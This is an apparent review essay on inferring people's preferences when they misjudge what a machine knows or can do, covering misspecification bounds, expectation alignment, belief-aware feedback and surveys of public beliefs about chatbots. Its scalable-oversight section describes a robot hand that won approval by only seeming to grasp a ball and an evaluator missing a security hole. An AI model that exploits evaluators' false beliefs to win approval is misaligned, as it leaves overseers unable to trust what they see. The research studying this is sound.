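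When the robot treated biased people as noisily rational, its estimates of their preferences could be worse than its beliefs before it observed them. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one farther away. A robot that assumes they compared the two will conclude that the distant reward can't be much larger. Knowing the type of bias, but not its exact strength, was often enough for the robot to do better than it did by assuming noisy rationality.

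A biased person could even reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the robot had a correct model of the person. In a driving simulation, the robot had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function, so the robot typically gave the right answer a probability of about 25%, the same as guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged too. That raised the typical probability to about 50%.

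A bias therefore helps the learner when it makes people with different preferences behave more differently. Overestimating what an assistant knows tends to make them behave more alike. In the earlier allergy example, people who thought the assistant already knew whether they had an allergy mostly didn't mention nuts either way, so even a learner that modeled this belief correctly would learn little from a short request. Underestimating the assistant is more likely to help, because people then say things they would otherwise leave out.

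Later models represent people's beliefs explicitly, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that a learner can recover a reward function even from choices based on false beliefs about the environment.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behavior is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that they can, and found conditions that prevent this.

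In Hong and colleagues' example of the worst case, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes their taste, and is near 0 if they like low numbers and near 1 if they like high ones. The person chooses 1, and a learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ very close to 0 enormously overvalue a tiny range of numbers next to 1. The choice of 1 could then come from someone who likes low numbers, and the estimate would be wrong by almost the whole scale. If the range is narrow enough, the learner's model is still almost perfect by the usual measure. Hong and colleagues proved that such a case exists for any data set in which people choose from a continuous range of actions.

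They consider this unlikely in practice, because the strange habit has to affect exactly the choices that the learner observes. People's misjudgments of machines are less contrived, but they also affect exactly those choices. Someone who thinks the assistant knows about their allergy is more likely to send the kind of short request that the learner then has to interpret.

The reassuring result is a bound on the average error:

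average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is zero when the model predicts behavior perfectly and grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the real ones. The number c measures how sharply the evidence favors one value of the parameters over nearby values.

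Suppose a learner assumes that people set a thermostat to the temperature they like, with a typical random error of one degree, but they actually set it half a degree too high on average, with the same random error. After many observations, the learner's estimate will be half a degree too high, a squared error of 0.25. The model error is 0.125 and c is 1, so the bound is 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, which equals the actual squared error.

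The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple example that violates this natural-sounding condition. In a small grid, moving up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

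The bound also applies to people with false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. This is closer to misjudging a machine, since it includes someone who is wrong about how a robot responds to its controls, but it does not cover beliefs about what a learner knows. The bound is also very loose. With the five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factor of 0.98 used in the paper's grid experiments, it limits the model error to 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs.

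The experiments are more encouraging than that number. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, and a learner then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's behavior. The learner's estimate kept improving as the researchers changed its model of the pilot from a near-perfect one to one that flew like these people. The learner had to infer only the pad's position, a single number, so the result may not extend to more complicated preferences.

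Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error as the squared distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance even though the person's preferences stay the same. The distance can also be small when two reward functions rank behaviors in opposite orders, if all their values are tiny. They instead use a measure that is 0 when two reward functions rank all possible behaviors the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways.

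By this measure, the noisy rationality model provably cannot guarantee a good estimate if the person's behavior differs from it, however slightly. The same is true of arbitrarily small mistakes about how much the person discounts the future or how actions lead to outcomes.

This can happen when preferences are weak. Suppose one person slightly prefers tea and chooses it 50.25% of the time, while another slightly prefers coffee and chooses tea 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in how often someone chooses tea is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

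A wrong noise parameter, by contrast, does not affect the inferred ranking if the learner has enough data. It mattered in the earlier rug example only because the learner had seen just one or two choices.

The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits the data best and that the log-concavity condition holds, while Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid part of the problem, but only if the true one remains. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall strength of preferences, so reversing a very weak preference can count as much as reversing a strong one.

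An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), proved that a departure from the model is harmless if and only if each person still behaves as the model predicts for someone with equivalent preferences. This holds whatever causes the departure, so it also applies to false beliefs about the learner. The allergy example fails the test because a person with an allergy who thinks the assistant knows about it sends the message that the model predicts for someone without one.

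Most of this research also assumes that people's behavior stays the same over time, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out about earlier models of people in reward inference. But people's beliefs about an assistant change as they use it. If a request doesn't mention an allergy, that could mean in the first week that the user has none, and six months later that they think the assistant already knows about it.

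## 2024 and 2025: putting the person's beliefs about the machine into the model

A learner that receives a short request does not have to decide what the person thinks it already knows. It can give each possibility a probability. In the curry example, people with a nut allergy leave nuts unmentioned 10% or 80% of the time, depending on whether they think the assistant already knows. A learner that considers both kinds of speaker equally likely uses the average, 45%. With the 95% for people without an allergy, the probability of an allergy after a short request is

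0.45 / (0.45 + 0.95) = 0.45 / 1.40 = 32%

| What people think | Correct probability | Pragmatic learner | Literal learner | Mixed learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows nothing about them | 9.5% | 9.5% | 50% | 32% |
| The assistant already knows | 45.7% | 9.5% | 50% | 32% |

The mixed learner is wrong in both cases, but its largest error is 23 percentage points, compared with 36 for the pragmatic learner and 40 for the literal one.

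The change can also affect what the assistant does. If serving nuts to someone with an allergy is again five times as bad as leaving them out needlessly, the assistant should leave them out whenever the probability of an allergy is above one in six. The mixed learner's estimate is above that, so it leaves them out, as the literal learner did. This caution does more good than harm if people think the assistant already knows about their allergies. If they think it knows nothing, the caution does more harm than good, because 95 needless omissions prevent only 10 dangerous meals, which are as bad as 50 needless omissions.

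The even odds were a guess, and a real assistant would need a credible estimate of how often people assume it knows. The estimate can be rough when one mistake is much worse than the other. With the numbers above, leaving nuts out is better if more than about 13% of people with an allergy assume the assistant knows.

Milli and Dragan's earlier attempt at mixing is a reason for caution. Their mix of teaching and doing did not improve their learner's estimates, although a mix with even 1% teaching predicted real demonstrations far better than one with none. The best-fitting mix for each person also tended toward one extreme or the other, so an average may describe few people well. These results may not apply here, because their mix concerned whether people were teaching, not what people thought the learner knew.

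### Rewards written for a machine that works differently

The mixed learner allows for one mistaken belief about one fact. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) presents a framework built around everything a person believes about what a machine can do and where its actions lead. The person instructs the machine by writing a reward function.

1. The person has a model of the machine, which covers the actions open to it and the results of each. The machine plans with a different model, which the framework treats as the true one.
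2. The person has expectations. Each one names some situations and limits how often the machine should be in them, such as "never" for a flooded room or "more than never" for the kitchen.
3. The person chooses a reward function that seems sufficient. In the person's own model, every plan that the machine might choose for that reward function meets all the expectations.
4. The machine looks for the best plan in its own model. The reward function is misspecified if at least one optimal plan there breaks an expectation.

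"Misspecified" here describes the reward function, not the learner's model of the person. The person may have reasoned perfectly and still have written a misspecified reward function, because it suited the machine they had in mind and not the actual one. Having people list their expectations would not fully solve the problem, because the list could be very long and people would leave out things they thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

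Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function works in both models. A machine can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the machine can do nothing more after either. The person wants the safe state and believes that the left switch leads there, but it is really the right one. There are three possibilities:

- If pressing left earns more, the person approves of the reward function, and the machine presses left and ends up in the unsafe state.
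- If pressing right earns more, the machine would end up in the safe state, but the person expects the opposite and rejects the reward function.
- If both earn the same, the person sees that the machine might press either switch, and rejects this reward function too.

The proof depends on attaching rewards to the presses. The machine cannot act in the final states, so it earns nothing there. If the person could write "1 for ending up safe, 0 for ending up unsafe", that rule would work in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to look for a single true reward function. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that a person's mistakes about the machine affect their instructions about *how* to do something but may not affect their description of the outcome they want.

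Their algorithm tries to recover the expectations behind a reward function. It covers the common case in which the person wants the machine to visit some places and avoid others, but the machine doesn't know which. Suppose someone sends a robot to the kitchen and believes the only way there is through the hall, because they think the nursery door is locked. Every optimal plan in the person's model goes through the hall and none enters the nursery, so the robot can infer that the hall might be required and the nursery might be forbidden. If some optimal plans in the person's model crossed the dining room and others did not, the robot could infer that the dining room was neither forbidden nor required, because otherwise the person would have written a different reward function.

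The robot knows that the nursery is open. It looks for a plan that visits every place that might be required and avoids every place that might be forbidden. Going through the hall does both, so the robot doesn't need to ask anything. If a delivery is blocking the hall, no such plan exists, so the robot asks about the places that prevent one. For instance, it might ask whether it needs to avoid the nursery. It searches again after each answer until it finds a plan or establishes that no plan will work.

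Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, including one with a moving walkway that the simulated person didn't know about. The algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the world, with the most in a walkway world of 121 squares. It took less than four minutes even on the largest grids. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the reward function a person wrote as a clue to the one they really want. That method's plans broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while the new algorithm is guaranteed to break none.

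The comparison was uneven because the older method could not ask questions. The guarantee requires the robot to know exactly what the person believes about it and to get correct answers. The researchers supplied both, and no real people took part. They also did not address people who underestimate how well a machine can plan, although the third step of the framework could account for them.

### Leaving out what seems inevitable

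The robot can manage with less information about the person. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, assume only that the robot has a set of models the person might hold. In their example, a tourist asks an assistant for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to walk across the river and through the center. They may be looking forward to the walk, but they don't mention it because they think every route includes it. The assistant gives them a metro route, which leaves out the walk.

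Tulli and colleagues call a situation a bottleneck if every successful path to the goal must pass through it. The river crossing is a bottleneck in the tourist's model but not in the assistant's. People have no reason to ask for something they consider unavoidable, so the bottlenecks in their model are the natural places to look for unstated wishes.

Tulli and colleagues treat the river as something the tourist may want but saw no need to request, whereas a pragmatic learner would conclude from the tourist's silence that it doesn't matter. The same reasoning would apply to someone who thinks an assistant knows about their nut allergy. They assume any order will result in a meal without nuts, so they don't ask for one.

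The method collects the bottlenecks from all the models the person might hold. This is possible even if there are infinitely many models, because bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are to succeed. The method then finds which bottlenecks the assistant can include in a single plan. If the assistant can include them all, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it plans its questions to minimize their expected number, assuming each bottleneck is equally likely to be wanted or unwanted.

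The assistant should first ask about bottlenecks it cannot reach. Suppose the bridge is closed. If the tourist insists on crossing it, no plan can satisfy them and there is no point in asking more questions. Otherwise, the assistant can ignore the bridge. Asking early wastes no questions, since the assistant would have to settle this eventually.

In simulations on grids of 16 squares, the method needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On grids of 64 squares, it needed about 3.2 questions in three of the four types of environment, compared with 11.6. In the fourth, which had few bottlenecks, it saved no questions. Each setting had only three runs, and Tulli and colleagues left tests with people to future work. The method also relies on people recognizing what they want when asked about it, even if they could not have listed it in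 advance.

### Giving feedback credit for what the evaluator believed

People also judge behavior after seeing it, and they can be wrong about what they saw. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgments of people who watched videos of it. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behavior.

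Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback according to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the learner knows that the evaluator believed the ball had been grasped, it can infer from the approval that the evaluator wants the ball grasped, and reward real grasps from then on.

They describe behavior by its features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". Each feature has a value r, which is how much the person wants it. The real strength of each feature is λ, and the strength the evaluator believes it has is ε. Then

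true value of the behavior = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

feedback = ε₁r₁ + ε₂r₂ + …

The values of r are the same in both equations, so a learner that knows ε can work them out from the feedback and use them to score what really happened. In a simple version of the robot hand, feature 1 is "holding the ball" and feature 2 is "in front of the ball". The hand is in front of the ball, so λ is (0, 1), but the evaluator believes it is holding the ball, so ε is (1, 0). If the feedback is 1, a learner that uses λ infers that r₂ = 1 and rewards the trick, while one that uses ε infers that r₁ = 1 and rewards holding the ball.

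Lang and Forré show how few judgments this can take with an invented child, Alice, who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting story 4's features from three times story 2's leaves one unit of moral lessons and nothing else, so Alice's value for moral lessons is 3 × 1 − 4 = −1. Her other ratings then give values of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling and 1 for scariness. With these four numbers, the learner can predict her rating of any story whose features it knows.

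The method fails if the evaluator never notices a feature. In another example, someone rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. They see no hole in any of the four, so the value they place on security holes is multiplied by zero in every equation. Any value then fits their feedback, including a positive one that would reward security holes. Adding one piece of code with a hole they notice solves the problem, even if they still miss the first hole.

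More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the learner can build the real features of every possible behavior by scaling and adding the combinations of features that the evaluator believed they saw. Reliable prior knowledge can make up for a missing combination. For example, if we knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons by exactly the same amount, Alice would not need to rate story 3.

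This requires the learner to know what the evaluator believes, but nobody has a complete list of the features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore allow the learner to use a different model if it *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every pairing of values and feedback that the true model can. A covering model may leave more ambiguity about the values than the true model does, but if it leaves none, the learner infers the right values.

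In the paper's example, a robot hand should press a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator looks from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower one, but doesn't care how the scene is oriented. A covering model can list every arrangement of hand and button separately, as long as it gives the same value to arrangements that are rotations or mirror images of each other. This rule, together with the knowledge that only presses can earn a reward, removes the ambiguity. Without the rule about mirror images, the model could assign +1 to a press in one arrangement and −1 to a press in its mirror image. The evaluator would consider both arrangements equally likely, so the two values would cancel and the feedback could never reveal the mistake.

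For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they could use an earlier, less capable version of the model, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. They have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that an instruction may change a model's answers without changing its internal representations. In that case, the instructed model would still represent a security hole that the evaluator had missed, and the learner would treat the evaluator's approval as approval of the hole.

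Their simplest suggestion applies when the evaluator lacks information but not understanding. The system that learns from the feedback should then be given only what the evaluator saw, such as the video, and not the full record of what the robot did. This prevents it from linking approval to details the evaluator could not see.

### From what the machine did to what it knows

Lang and Forré's theory concerns beliefs about a machine's *behavior*, such as an evaluator's mistaken belief about a grasp the machine has already attempted. It doesn't cover someone who leaves an allergy out of a request because they wrongly think the machine knows about it, and so wrongly predicts what it will do next. The theory's central idea would still apply if the learner treated a request as evidence that the person wanted the result they expected. If someone who thinks the assistant knows about their nut allergy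 says "Order me a curry", the learner would then interpret this as a request for a curry without nuts.

The condition for removing ambiguity would also apply here. A learner can discover that nuts matter to someone only if that person sometimes thinks nuts might end up in the meal. If they always assume the assistant has kept nuts out, their requests will never reveal the allergy, just as the evaluator's ratings never revealed their view of security holes.

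Finding out what the person believes would be harder. A learner can often get the video that an evaluator watched, but it has no record of what a user thinks the learner remembers. These beliefs also change. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched simulated robots learn by trial and error. Early on, they often inferred that a robot lacked knowledge, but they almost never did by the last phase, when its behavior had settled. Similarly, a user who has watched an assistant get several orders right may conclude that it knows more than it does, so a model of the user's beliefs would need regular updating.

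### When beliefs and preferences explain the same behavior

Each of these methods needs information about what the person believes, because it can be impossible to tell beliefs and preferences apart using behavior alone.

Suppose the assistant receives 200 requests for a curry, records only whether each one mentions nuts, and finds that 175 do not. One explanation is that half of the people have a nut allergy and all of those think the assistant already knows. Another is that only about 9% have the allergy and all of those think the assistant knows nothing. With the rates from the earlier example, both explanations predict 175 requests that don't mention nuts, but people with the allergy would make 46% of those requests under the first and 1% under the second. More requests of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but a reliable figure for how common the allergy is would,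 as would a survey of what people think the assistant knows.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and false beliefs. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Someone who orders a curry might want curry and plan well. They might also hate curry and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing at all and order curry regardless. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

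Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior. The absurd explanations contain little else, so they are among the simplest, while a realistic account of someone's wants, biases and beliefs takes longer to write down. Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, so the argument holds only for reasonable languages, and nobody has defined precisely which languages are reasonable.

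In practice, a designer can assume that people are not perfectly bad at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept such assumptions and argue only that they can't be derived from the observed behavior. The two explanations of the 175 requests are a more practical problem because both are sensible.

One solution is to restrict what the person may believe. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, which in outline is

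P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs) × P(actions | goal, beliefs)

To make the calculation workable, it then assumes that the person knows their surroundings perfectly. The learner still has to infer what those surroundings are, but it no longer has to consider that the person may have false beliefs about them. This assumption would rule out a person's misjudgments of a machine, which are the problem here.

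The alternative is to measure beliefs separately. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for beliefs about how controls work. They first observed people doing tasks with known goals, so they could attribute odd behavior to false beliefs about the controls. They looked for the belief that made the observed actions most probable, then used it to interpret behavior whose goal was unknown.

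A single known task is not enough. If a person always steers toward the same target, a learner can explain all their actions by assuming they think every button leads there. That explanation fails when the person has several targets.

In simulations on a grid, this two-step method recovered accurate reward functions from users with false beliefs, while a standard method that assumed their beliefs were true did not. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than guessing but much worse than the two-step method, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

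Reddy and colleagues also tested twelve real people, who played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites and often crashed. Their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game, so the researchers built an assistant that worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower version and steered it there in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

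The improvement shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but players may not have held them. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know how something works and still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. Slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower. This part of the study inferred only where players wanted to go next, not their reward functions.

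A similar test could work for beliefs about what an assistant knows. Researchers could ask people to order meals for someone with an allergy, and count how often they mention the allergy to an assistant they have used before and to a new one. The measured rates would replace the invented ones in the allergy example. But people may mention an allergy more often when they have just read about it on an instruction sheet than when they have lived with it for years.

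Even a learner that could separate beliefs from preferences would sometimes have to decide whether to act on a preference or request that rests on a false belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly think it has little effect on their health. The person with an allergy doesn't raise this problem, because they never wanted nuts and their false belief changed only what they said. The choice is harder when a false belief about the machine changes what the person asks it to do. Someone who doesn't know that an assistant can compare fares may ask it to book a particular train. The assistant could book a cheaper one, which they might have preferred had they known, but they may have had another reason for choosing the one they named.

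## 2024 to 2026: measuring what people think machines know

A learner can allow for people's beliefs about it only if its designer knows roughly what those beliefs are. Researchers have measured these beliefs by asking people directly and by watching how people talk to a machine or interpret what it says. The two methods sometimes give different results.

### Computers that seem old or new

People once expected little of machines as conversational partners. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, describe studies from the 2000s in which people guiding a robot around a room almost always gave directions from the robot's point of view. Some got up from their chairs and turned to face the same way as the robot. People used their own point of view more often when the robot could talk.

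In 2011, Duran and colleagues found similar caution in listeners. Participants heard requests such as "give me the folder on the right" from a partner who sometimes sat across the table, where the partner's right was the participant's left. More participants adopted the partner's viewpoint if they believed the partner was a computer. They apparently assumed that a computer could not adjust to their viewpoint, so they had to adjust instead.

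Starting in 2021, Loy and Demberg ran a similar task online and found the opposite. They counted the participants who mostly interpreted requests from their own viewpoint.

| Experiment | Partner, as described to participants | Participants who mostly used their own viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First ("left" and "right") | Human | 81% |
| | Computer | 89% |
| Second ("front" and "back") | Human | 8% |
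| | Computer | 31% |
| Third | Computer that seemed basic and outdated | 38% |
| | Computer that seemed modern and capable | 56% |

The paper reports 56% for the modern computer, but the counts beside it give 60%. Either way, people made less effort for a computer that seemed capable. Loy and Demberg conclude that people now expect such a machine to do more of the work of understanding. If speakers think the same way, they would make less careful requests to a more impressive assistant, but these experiments tested only listeners.

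The type of partner also mattered much less than the type of request. With a human partner, 81% of people used their own viewpoint for "left" and "right", but only 8% did for "front" and "back". In the first experiment, Loy and Demberg excluded a third of the people they recruited because those people doubted that the partner or the interaction was real.

### How people word things for a machine

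Speakers do not reliably allow for what a machine can see. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from 56 people who took turns with a speech agent naming and picking out pictures on a grid. Participants were told that the agent could not see the pictures on gray squares. Sometimes a participant had to name a small hammer when the grid also contained a larger one. The participant needed to say "the small hammer" if the agent could see both, but "the hammer" was enough if the larger one was on a gray square.

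Participants said "small" nearly as often when only they could see the larger object. The extra word would do little harm to a literal learner, but a pragmatic learner would look for a reason behind it and might decide that the person cares about size. So speaking from one's own viewpoint can add misleading details to a request as well as leave out necessary ones.

Half the agents in this experiment began their descriptions with "uh" or "um". Participants rated the agent's competence before and after the game, and their ratings fell for the fluent agent but held steady for the hesitant one. Jacka and colleagues expected the hesitations to reduce unnecessary uses of "small" by drawing attention to the agent's limits. The estimated effect was in the opposite direction, but the results were too uncertain to show an effect either way. A design choice that changes how competent a machine seems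 may therefore have little effect on how people speak to it, or an unintended one.

Outside the laboratory, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customer messages to human agents with customer messages to chatbots built on language models. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. Informativeness and clarity did not differ significantly. Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, but they report no measure of length.

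They illustrate the difference in style with an example they had a language model write. A polite request for help with flights and hotels in Paris next month becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?", which drops the greeting and the grammar but keeps the facts.

This is some evidence against the idea that people tell machines less, but the customers were not assigned at random, so those who reached a human may have had different problems from those who reached a chatbot. The scoring model also read only the messages, so it could detect useful details in them but not facts that customers had left out because they seemed obvious. And even if people give a chatbot the same details as a human agent, those details may not be enough for the chatbot if the human agent knows more about the situation.

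The difference in style had a small practical effect. Zhang and Yu trained a model on messages to human agents to recognize what customers wanted, then tested it on messages to chatbots. Adding both blunter and more formal versions of the training messages improved its accuracy by 2.9%. Rewriting the chatbot messages to resemble those sent to humans reduced accuracy by 1.9%, possibly because it removed clues to what the customers meant.

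### What one answer suggests about the next

Someone new to a chatbot usually tries a few questions and guesses what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) surveyed people to measure these guesses. Each person read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

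When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used mostly those pairs in the next round. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

If a model got a chemistry question wrong, people were likely to revise their view of whether it could answer one about metabolism. A correct answer about a television sitcom didn't change their view of its arithmetic. Wrong answers also changed people's beliefs about another question more often than right ones did, an estimated 46% of the time compared with 32%, using BERT. This makes sense when the first question is easy, because a right answer is little evidence of ability, while a wrong one suggests that the model will fail harder questions too.

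Such guesses work if a machine's abilities are distributed like a person's. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which they are not. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model can answer every question that the first can. But a user who sees the second model do well may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and give it single-variable calculus as well.

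Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the second model all 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly, an accuracy of 67%. The second model provides 100 more correct answers than the first but also 100 wrong ones, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

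Vafa and colleagues built this cost into a score for real models. For each question, the score depends on a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer correctly:

- If the model answers correctly, it earns points equal to the belief.
- If it answers wrongly, it earns α × (1 − belief).

They then divided the total by the highest possible total. Relying on a wrong answer is α times as bad as missing a right one, so a sensible person would use the model only if they thought its chance of being right was at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table gives the scores of four of the eight models at different thresholds.

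| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when mistakes were penalized lightly and lowest when they were penalized very heavily. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to people becoming too confident about a large model's other abilities after seeing it succeed. Llama-2, for instance, worked out who was playing where after some soccer players traded positions, then failed a nearly identical problem.

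The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong. The scores of 0.379 and 0.392 therefore mean that, on the questions each model failed, people put the chance of a correct answer at a little over 60% on average for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The score also counts a 60% belief as using the model 60% of the time, but someone who needed to be 99% sure would hardly use either model.

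Nobody in the study chose tasks for a model, either. The score uses BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. All eight models are now far behind the best ones, so their ranking is only of historical interest. But the argument about uneven abilities still applies to any model that fails at things people consider easier than what it has just done.

Models can learn to predict how people will judge a machine's abilities, which is useful for learners that need to model people's beliefs. Given two pairs of questions, one that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2024, GPT-4, a more capable model, ranked them correctly only 64% of the time when given ten examples but no training on the task.

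### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People can misjudge whether a model knows an answer even after reading its response. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 301 people. Participants read questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most questions were too specialized for them to check. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers and did not show to participants.

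In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers said that people are too confident overall and that, as a separate problem, they are bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers measured the second problem by how often people's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
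|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

Guessing would again give 50%, so people could barely tell when to believe the model, although the model's internal probabilities contained much better information.

The finding that people were overconfident may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, although the full set of multiple-choice questions contained few on which the models had very low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right, so someone with an accurate idea of how often a chatbot is right in general would have looked overconfident in this experiment.

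In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

If people approve of a long, wrong answer because they believe it, a learner that relies on their approval may wrongly conclude that they like long answers. Steyvers and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so this effect on a learner is a conjecture.

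A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether its answers are correct, so people who knew exactly how confident a model was would still often be wrong about what it knew. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews results for realistic factual questions and finds that models mostly score between 70% and 85% on the measure in the table. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require withholding more than half of its correct answers.

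### A database, a script or a person

Trust in an answer may depend on where people think it comes from. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes their published data.

| What the chatbot does | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
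| Guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer written by a person in the background | 6% |

The survey counted the second answer as correct. Regular users did no better than other people, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database. Only about half of all respondents knew that "hallucination" means an AI system makes things up, and chatbot users were no more likely to know this than non-users.

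The blog post argues that people who imagine a database will trust chatbots too much, which is plausible, but the survey did not test this. Some other wrong beliefs could lead people to expect too little. Someone who believes that a chatbot follows a script has no reason to explain an unusual problem to it, because no script would cover the problem. The survey question is also a simplification, since many chatbots can search the web before they answer.

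### Reading between a machine's lines

Listeners who think a speaker is trying to help them can infer more than the words literally mean. *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024) tested whether people do this with ChatGPT. Forty participants saw three shapes and a one-word message, supposedly from ChatGPT, that referred to one of them. In a typical case, the message was "red", and the shapes included a red square and a red circle. Participants knew that "circle" was an available message and "square" was not. A helpful speaker who meant the circle would have said "circle", so "red" should mean the square.

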